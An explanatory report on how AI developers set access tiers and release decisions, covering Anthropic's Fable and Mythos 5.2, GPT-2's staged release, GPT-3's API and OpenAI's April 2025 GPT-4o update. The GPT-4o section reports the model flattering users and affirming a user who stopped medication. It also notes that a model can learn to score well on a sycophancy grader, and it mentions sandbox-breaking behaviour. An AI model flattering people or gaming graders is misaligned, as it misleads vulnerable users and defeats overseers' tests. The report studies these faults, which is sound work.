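# How access tiers and release decisions shape the development and safety testing of frontier AI

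## What access decisions are and what they can change

Companies that develop AI decide who may use each model they build, in what form and under which limits. Since 2026, governments have taken part in some of those decisions for frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Access decisions affect how a company trains a model, which protections it builds around it, who can test it and what people learn from its use.

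In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. The public can use Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's apps, its developer platform and the large cloud providers. Anthropic gives direct access to Claude Mythos 5.2 only to security teams and life scientists it has vetted, though other Enterprise customers can use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes Fable and Mythos as "the same underlying model" with different limits on its use. When a Fable user asks for a program that exploits a software flaw, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Most biology research tasks go to another older model, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos users get answers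 to these requests from the full model at the same price. Outside those fields the two should behave alike. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific tasks for AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered.

### The separate choices in a release

A developer releasing an AI system has to decide who gets access, through which interface, with which safeguards, when, and under what monitoring. It can make most of these decisions independently of one another. Much of the debate, however, treats release as either open or closed. Toh and Jain (2026) object in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that this conflates how capable a system may become with who may obtain it.

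A general release makes a model available to everyone who accepts the ordinary terms of use, while a restricted release makes it available only to users whom the developer or a government has chosen. Users who get a model on the same terms form an access tier. The public is one tier, and vetted organisations, outside evaluators and the developer's own staff are often separate tiers.

The interface determines how much of the model the developer gives out. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose). A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and offer an API (application programming interface), through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers.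 A finished product such as a chat app gives users less freedom, since nobody can build other software on it. A developer can also share only the model's outputs. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of DeepMind, which shared its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions about COVID-19 protein structures with biologists before it had built a way for them to query the model.

Some models that anyone may download need hardware that many people can't afford. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end processors, which cost $200,000 or more upfront, not including servers.

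Safeguards are any measures that limit harmful use of a model. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They can also add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers for signs of danger. When a classifier flags an exchange, the service can block it or pass the request to a less capable model. Passing the request on is called fallback, and it is what Fable users encounter. A harmless request that a classifier stops by mistake is a false positive. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. Developers try to find jailbreaks before attackers do as part of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are hard to tune because much knowledge is dual use. For example, engineers and criminals may type the same request for a method of finding software flaws, whether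 they plan to repair the flaws or exploit them.

Developers also choose when to widen access. In a staged release, they do so in steps and observe what happens between them. Anthropic at first considered its Mythos class of models too disruptive for any existing safeguards, then released a public version less than three months later, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A staged release can fail. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, as Solaiman (2023) recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

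A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and make that monitoring a condition of access. Anthropic keeps the data of Fable and Mythos users for 30 days by default. It said in June 2026 that this was to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false positives, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor their use in this way. Hosting sites can take down their copies, but Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that motivated users will still have theirs, and that the developer cannot make anyone install a fix.

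*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives rough estimates of these differences. Its model sets exposure to misuse through an ordinary public API at 1. Open weights double that figure, and safety filters on the API lower it to between 0.45 and 0.60. Limiting the API to trusted users lowers it further, to between 0.001 for the least sophisticated attackers and 0.09 for the most sophisticated, who may get in through front companies, compromised accounts or insiders. All of these values are assumptions. Replacing them with measurements would require data such as how often identity checks accept the wrong person and how often jailbreaks succeed.

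### Structured access and the release gradient

Much of this vocabulary comes from two works that predate today's schemes. In 2022, Shevlane wrote about a debate over "publication norms", in which AI researchers asked which code and models they should publish and which they should withhold. Shevlane started from the idea that software is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can use. Selective publishing works badly for dual-use information, because the recipient learns either too little to use the technology or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers who were worried about offensive outputs published their chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users had no working chatbot unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them the full version.

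The alternative is to let people use a system without giving them the information behind it, which Shevlane called structured access. This requires *use controls*, which govern who may use the system and for what. A developer can build these into the software, for example by leaving out a skill, or into the procedure, by vetting users. It also requires *modification and reproduction controls*, which stop users from retraining or copying the model to remove the use controls. A developer that publishes a model's weights largely gives up control over modification, which makes the use controls easy to remove. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API, and the chapter already mentions tiered access for different types of user.

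One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replied that open publication does not distribute that power either, because each recipient becomes free to use the technology but gains no say over how others use it. Governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access instead, but this answers the objection only if someone builds such a framework. The objection still largely applies where a company alone chooses the users.

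Solaiman's 2023 release gradient has six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. As a release becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study the system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over it. More closed releases concentrate power in the few companies rich enough to build such systems. The developer separately chooses whether to admit everyone or only selected users. Solaiman based the scheme on systems that developers disclosed between 2018 and 2022, and it only partly fits the products of 2026. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would both fall under API access, although one is public and the other gated. The levels also don't capture the products' different safeguards, which are the reason for having two products.

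### Where an access decision acts on a model

An access decision can affect a model's training, safeguards and testing, and the evidence gathered from its use.

An access decision can change how a model is trained. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights knows that users can strip out trained refusals, so it might remove papers on altering viruses from the training data to keep the model from learning much about the subject. If it planned to serve only vaccine laboratories, it might leave the papers in. This reasoning has some support. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times more effective against later harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though the removal may also weaken the model's useful abilities.

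Access decisions can change a developer's safeguards. If a hospital's security team and an extortionist both ask a public model for code that breaks into the same type of server, the developer cannot tell them apart, so its classifier has to block both or neither. If the hospital can apply for a separate tier, the developer can keep the public classifier strict without shutting the hospital out. Restricting access can also delay better safeguards, because a developer whose only users are fifty trusted firms has less reason to build a good classifier soon.

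Access also limits what testers can measure. An outside laboratory that gets an ordinary account two weeks before launch can measure how often the developer's safety classifier lets a dangerous request through, but not what the model would do for someone who got past the classifier, because the laboratory never sees the model without it. If the results are reassuring, the laboratory would need a version with the safeguards off to know whether the model is harmless or the classifier is just effective.

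Access decisions also affect how much a developer learns from use. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose of a common drug in one conversation out of 100,000. If two hundred organisations hold a total of 10,000 conversations a day, the fault will appear about once every ten days. If they are all security firms, it may never appear, because nobody will ask about medicine. Ten million public conversations a day would produce about a hundred cases daily. This would cause far more harm, but the developer would probably discover the fault much earlier, provided that someone is monitoring. With open weights, the cases would still occur, but the developer might not hear of any of them.

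In practice the four are hard to separate. For the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 release, Help Net Security reports, Anthropic limited the model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI research and recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous Fable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the outside evaluators METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. Anthropic also monitors use across multiple requests for patterns of misuse. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this followed from the plan to sell the model to everyone and how much the company would have done anyway.

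### The main positions

One school of thought holds that defenders should get strong models first. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, named this strategy "differential access" in its 2025 report *Asymmetry by Design*. The strategy is to promote access to lower-risk cyber capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and, at its strictest, deny access by default, so that defenders gain more than attackers. Early evidence is encouraging for firms with access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that they more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access.

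Advocates of wide release answer that limiting a capability to a few organisations protects few people. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that access for 200 organisations "barely moves the needle", and that defenders can match attackers' speed only when everyone can use the model on their own code. Wide use can also reveal effects of a system that, as Solaiman notes, may not be detectable before deployment.

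Others want the government, not the companies, to decide who gets access. An article in War on the Rocks calls on the US administration to decide who gets full-strength cyber tools, and proposes verified, logged and auditable access for federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and cleared contractors. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds that developers design their programmes without a full view of the threats, while the government has classified intelligence. Toh and Jain want regulators to administer the tiers.

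Toh and Jain count NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face among the supporters of open weights. Supporters value open weights because people can run the model privately, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, audit it without asking permission and depend less on a handful of providers. No hosted service can fully offer these benefits.

The most restrictive position is that some systems should not be available to anyone. Toh and Jain's scheme sets a level of capability above which no one should build or deploy a system under any access rules. A milder version keeps a finished model inside the company. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that this may reduce misuse, but that the benefit for defence is narrow and depends on one vendor's private decisions about whom to help.

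## GPT-2 and GPT-3: staged release and access through an API

The first two cases are the language model GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its much larger successor GPT-3, released in 2020. Both are far weaker than the models that leading developers sell today, but developers still use the two release methods OpenAI tried on them. OpenAI widened access to GPT-2 in steps. With GPT-3, it kept the weights private and let people use the model through an API. The case for releasing models early and learning from their use also dates from this period.

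### Four releases in nine months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt for a page or more, but even on topics that were common in its training data, only about half of its samples were reasonable. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Despite these flaws, OpenAI was worried about misuse. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing.

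OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest version of GPT-2, but withheld the training data, training code and larger versions. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications.

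The February announcement contained no timetable for the larger versions. In May OpenAI said it would release them in steps and share the unreleased ones with partners.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training data, a first analysis of detection |
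| 20 August | 774 million | Technical report and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2 text and a summary of the model's known problems |

(OpenAI originally gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.)

For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, what evidence of use it had, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others would publish similar models. It released the 355-million-parameter version partly because it judged that many groups could already train a similar model.

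### What OpenAI and its partners studied

Four research groups got the full model before the public did. Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods can detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model.

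In August, OpenAI reported in *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019) that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen some of the samples to imitate a disinformation operation, so the figure partly reflects human selection. OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious. By November, Cornell had compared different sizes of the model. Readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version at 6.72 and the full model at 6.91, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019). Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million version, OpenAI became more inclined to release it.

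A weakness in this reasoning is that OpenAI was comparing the full model with one it had released eleven weeks earlier. The gain over the May version was 0.84 points, more than four times the gain over that later model. A developer that compares each version only with the previous one can gradually reach a level of risk that it would have refused to accept in a single release.

Nine months of staged release did not produce a dependable way to detect GPT-2's text. OpenAI estimated in August that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while its own research had reached the low to mid-90s. The requirement is so strict because people write so much that even a small error rate produces many false positives. If a site receives a million human posts a day, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of them will mislabel 50,000. In November OpenAI released a detector that caught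 about 95% of the full model's text, but said this was too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone. It also noted that publishing the detector would help adversaries evade it.

Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that it could generate propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI published the full model anyway, saying that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for using it that way, and no actual cases. The lack of known cases was weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI could not monitor how people used the versions it had published. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

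OpenAI had also chosen its own testers. A Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), later proposed that a neutral "staged release board" pick the early users. Such a board would bring in a wider range of uses, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Stages have no standard length, and Solaiman notes that substantial research on social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

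### Copies of the withheld model

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced a copy of the largest GPT-2. According to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Google had lent the computing power for free, and Leahy had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Leahy planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to.

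OpenAI helped Leahy evaluate the copy, which proved much weaker than the original. One measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing between when it predicts the next one, so a lower score is better. Leahy reported in *Addendum* (2019) that GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the copy 109 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage. The record before GPT-2 was 99. Leahy decided not to publish the model, partly because someone could have used it as a shortcut to a stronger one.

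Hugging Face also kept its large conversational model private, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI did the same with the large versions of Grover, a similar text generator. By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had published a full-size model.

The same month, *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) described a full-size copy of GPT-2 that anyone could download. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling had built it by adapting Grover's code. Training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided. The copy's perplexity was similar to the original's on most test datasets. The team argued that a great many people could do the same, and that defenders needed large models because these were the best tools for countering generated text.

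Withholding the largest GPT-2 thus kept a comparable model from the public for about six months. OpenAI published the original more than two months after the copy appeared, when others had already released larger models. It said it was completing the schedule at that point to give the field a test case of a full staged release. The delay may have been shorter for a malicious group, which would have had no reason to announce its own copy. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, concludes from the Brown copy that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could also have made one.

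### The charge of hype

OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, and on the day of the announcement many outlets ran stories about an AI too dangerous to release. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* suggested that a more accurate headline would have been that OpenAI had improved a text generator. Some machine-learning researchers accused the company of using the supposed danger as clickbait.

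Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, shared OpenAI's concern about misuse but thought secrecy was the wrong response. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Zhang distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, which society has to restrict, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once people know about them. Zhang argued that Photoshop did little damage because everyone knows photographs can be faked. Zhang also thought that withholding GPT-2 would slow research and make results harder to check, but would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

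Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that GPT-2 was a real advance, even if most of the improvement came from more data and computing power. Zelikman thought the Photoshop comparison failed because people mostly use words to inform one another. Someone could flood a forum with short, varied comments and create the appearance of a consensus, even if no single comment was very persuasive. Zelikman expected a public copy within a few months whatever OpenAI did, but thought withholding the model was valuable as practice on a case with limited consequences before a more dangerous one arrived.

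The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a rehearsal was worth hindering research, and less about GPT-2 itself. The rehearsal had some effect, since other laboratories adopted similar release plans. The feared wave of generated disinformation did not appear during the nine months, though OpenAI had few ways to detect it. The accusation of hype fits the headlines better than OpenAI's own text, which contained many reservations.

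People who had worked on the GPT-2 release were still arguing about it years later. Willison (2024), in *3rd June 2024*, reports that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, stood by the company's call for governments to monitor the progress and spread of AI, but warned that powers given to governments are hard to take back. In a 2025 document quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as an example of caution "disproportionate" to a system's apparent power. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history". OpenAI's 2019 posts give Brundage some support, because from May onwards they describe a gradual release with an assessment after each stage, which is close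 to the approach OpenAI contrasted with GPT-2 in 2025.

### GPT-3 and what OpenAI saw through the API

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving developers access to GPT-3 through an API, starting with a private beta and a waiting list. It did not publish the model's weights. Because every request ran on OpenAI's servers, the company could review what a customer planned to build, limit how much text the customer generated and how fast, look for violations of its rules, and cut the customer off. Shevlane later used this arrangement as the main example of structured access.

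OpenAI removed the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021. According to an ITPro article from that month, as summarised by the First Amendment Coalition, OpenAI had held the model back from developers until the company had best practices and content guidelines. OpenAI said it had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI's account of the API's first two years, describes misuse that the company had not prepared for. OpenAI had built its rules and detection around misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, malicious software. It then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

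OpenAI initially capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot with longer texts showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. OpenAI also limited the rate of requests to prevent spam, which had the unplanned benefit of helping customers control their spending.

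The API also affected how OpenAI trained later models. OpenAI at first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research tool and filtered toxic text from the training data less strictly than it might have. Once it had customers, it found that academic tests often missed the problems it saw in practice, so it built its own measures of toxicity and classifiers for content such as hate speech and self-harm. It then used the classifiers to filter training data. Developers also overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow users' intentions, although the work began as research on long-term safety.

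All of this is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders could not check it against the usage records. The company gave no breakdown of the "hundreds" of cases and was still exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. The sample was probably also skewed, because a government running a propaganda campaign has good reason to avoid a service that monitors its customers. The prevalence of spam on the API therefore does not show that influence operations were rare elsewhere. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* recommends that developers publish what they learn about misuse, which would at least let others compare their findings.

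### The argument for iterative deployment

This experience led OpenAI to a general policy it calls iterative deployment. A developer cannot predict in the laboratory everything that people will do with a model, as the medical spam showed, so it has to learn the rest from real use. Under the policy, it should release models early to a small group, fix what goes wrong and then widen access. It should start while models are still weak enough that mistakes do little harm, so that it has experience and working safeguards by the time they are more dangerous. In the 2025 document, OpenAI also assumes that AI improves through a series of increasingly useful systems, with no sudden jump, so that lessons from one system carry over to the next.

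The experience with GPT-3 supports the first part of this argument well, because OpenAI had studied misuse since 2018 and still guessed wrong about which kinds would be common. The assumption about progress is more open to doubt. If a new model is suddenly much better at something harmful, such as breaking into computer systems, years of experience with spam will help only a little. A developer that starts with a small group of users will also see fewer rare faults.

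The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that the developer can repair its mistakes at each step. With an API, the company can change a filter or close an account within hours, but it cannot undo harm that users have already caused or suffered. That is tolerable when the harm is spam, but not when a model helps someone start an epidemic. Mistakes are harder still to repair once the weights are published. In August 2019 OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might lead it to withhold the full GPT-2, but it had no way to recall the smaller version. A developer must also notice a mistake before it can repair it. The fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o came to light only after the company had released the update to everyone.

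## GPT-4o's April 2025 update: a fault found after release to everyone

In spring 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and GPT-4o was its default model. On 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI had taken nine months to release GPT-2 in full, but this update reached all of ChatGPT's users in about a day. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

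OpenAI published a brief explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. On 2 May it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which described the testing stage by stage. Later that year, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added details from the New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

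### The update and its withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and users started complaining almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more worrying exchange, in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, but did not say how often in either of its accounts.

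By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This was quick but could only reduce the problem. On Monday OpenAI started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault came from the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers to sample prompts, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. These ratings help identify bad answers, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several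 other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Wide access therefore helped cause the fault as well as expose it. The ratings came from ChatGPT users, and a developer with a few hundred vetted customers would have had far fewer ratings to train on.

### What the tests had shown

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before launch. One was offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI also used these evaluations to check the model's personality. The results generally looked good, but OpenAI later concluded that these evaluations were neither broad nor deep enough to catch sycophancy.

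The safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. A person who asks for an honest opinion of a bad plan is not malicious and may not mention anything that sounds dangerous, so a flattering answer could easily pass.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told the New York Times that the version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. But the test measured much the same thing that OpenAI had overvalued in training. If people like flattery, a model trained on their approval will do well in a test of their approval. More participants would not have fixed this. OpenAI did not say how many there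 were, but even one in a thousand weekly users would have been half a million people.

The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which staff who know the model well talk to it and judge how it behaves. Some of them said the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If they are right, part of the company had identified the fault before launch.

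OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite the doubts of a few experts, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought that overruling the experts on the basis of metrics was the biggest mistake. He has a good case, since the experts were the only people who noticed a problem before release.

OpenAI lacked an evaluation that measured sycophancy and counted in the launch decision. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A poor score would have given the expert testers quantitative evidence to weigh against the A/B results.

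### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would treat behaviour problems, including problems with a model's personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers could try a model and comment on it before launch. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations.

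The alpha phase would create a new access tier between OpenAI's staff and the public. Unlike people in an A/B test, its members would have chosen to take part and could describe what bothered them. They could report, for example, that they enjoyed an answer but didn't trust it, which a thumbs-up rating can't show.

OpenAI fairly quickly kept its promise to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports that GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a sycophancy test where lower is better, while the main GPT-5 model, which replaced it, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it makes the test result less convincing, because a model can learn to score well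 with a particular grader and still be sycophantic.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) don't give sycophancy scores, although both describe models built for everyday chat. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but outsiders can't tell from these documents whether the improvement lasted.

Both cards do report on a related danger. In October 2025 OpenAI described work with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising users in distress. It said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models, as quoted in LatestLY's *OpenAI Facing More Lawsuits*. By March 2026 it was testing models in long conversations with a simulated user who responds to what the model writes. This is an advance on the tests of April 2025, because a chatbot can encourage a delusion gradually without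 any single answer looking alarming.

It is harder to establish whether behaviour faults now block launches. GPT-5.3 Instant scored worse than its predecessor on self-harm, both in the standard test and in the simulated conversations. OpenAI released it anyway, saying that it had reviewed safety during online experiments and had not seen an increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to reassuring results from live users than to a warning from another test. This time it was checking whether the answers were safe, which is a better measure than whether people liked them. A lower score does not necessarily make a model unfit for release, but the system card does not give a score that would have stopped the launch.

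A clearer example of blocking is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes alignment evaluations (tests of whether the model behaves as intended) that can stop the model from going into wider use, even inside the company. OpenAI introduced them because Astra is good at hacking and can act on its own, so they are little evidence of whether OpenAI would delay ChatGPT's next update over an unpleasant or flattering personality.

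Commercial pressure works against a rule that lets qualitative concerns block a launch, and the rule is most likely to be tested when the model is popular. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% rise in daily active users by the end of the year.

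There is little sign of the alpha phase. The system cards for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant mention no volunteers who tried the models before launch. The nearest equivalent is the almost 200 early-access partners who, according to NeuronFeed, gave feedback on the larger GPT-5.5 model. Partners who try a model on their own business tasks are useful testers, but they are unlikely to notice if it is too eager to praise someone's poetry or encourage a break-up.

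OpenAI does announce at least some smaller updates. In an autumn 2026 entry in the ChatGPT release notes, OpenAI told users that GPT-6 Pro now responded faster and handled plugins better. The entry lists no known limitations, though OpenAI had promised to include those too.

### Testing on old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that might reduce the need to expose users to an untested model. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details and deletes the old model's last answer. The new model then writes its own answer, and automated graders look for faults. Nobody outside the company sees these answers, but they can show how the new model would respond to ordinary requests. Models also seem unable to tell the replayed conversations from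 real use.

OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and compared its predictions with what happened after release. For 20 kinds of bad behaviour, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 messages, the method might have predicted 15, or a little under 7. The worst estimates were off by a factor of around ten. The method cannot measure faults that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

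The April 2025 fault was common enough for such a test to pick up, provided that the graders treated flattery as a fault. That condition is significant because OpenAI's launch process had no measure of flattery at the time. OpenAI also uses automated auditing to look for faults it has not listed in advance, which might have helped. The simulation covers only a single answer, so it would be weaker at detecting a model that draws someone into a delusion over several weeks.

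OpenAI also searches conversations after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether the model caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. This approach suits faults that annoy or upset people, but it could miss sycophancy, which may please users, at least at first.

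### How far the case supports wide release

The update had passed the formal tests, but within two days of releasing it to everyone, OpenAI knew something was wrong. The episode supports a central claim of iterative deployment, that real use often reveals faults that laboratory tests miss. OpenAI drew the same lesson, writing that real-world use helps it notice subtle changes, such as those in tone and style.

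But a handful of employees had sensed this fault before launch, so finding it did not require hundreds of millions of users. The public's main contribution was to complain loudly enough that OpenAI could no longer set the concern aside. A few thousand volunteers who could send comments might well have achieved the same, so it is regrettable that there is so little evidence of the alpha phase.

Wide use was also slow to expose a less obvious version of the same fault. OpenAI had restored a March version of the model, known internally as GG, which was itself sycophantic. It did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Since March, he had been receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them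 as nobody else did. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The GPT-5 figures suggest how much of the problem remained. If sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users, they had been about three times as common with the GPT-4o version still in use that summer as with GPT-5.

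The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases span the spring and summer, so the version OpenAI withdrew after a few days probably accounts for few of them. A newspaper's collection of cases also cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI over harms to users, alleging among other things that ChatGPT's agreeable design reinforces dangerous beliefs, though no court has established this (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026).

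The people affected had not volunteered as testers. OpenAI had thought the update too subtle to announce properly, and three months later Georgetown Law was still asking whether and how the company had told users that some answers they received might have been harmful.

OpenAI could replace the model quickly because it ran on the company's own servers, but doing so became harder with time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a familiar companion, and Altman soon brought the old model back for paying customers. Users had known the version withdrawn in April for only a few days, but by August they had spent months with GPT-4o. Some of those who objected most were attached to the qualities that OpenAI was trying to reduce.

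## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing: a model reserved for selected defenders

On 7 April 2026, about a year after OpenAI gave its faulty GPT-4o update to everyone, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model it had trained, generally available. Instead, a programme called Project Glasswing would give access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had a model of similar skill.

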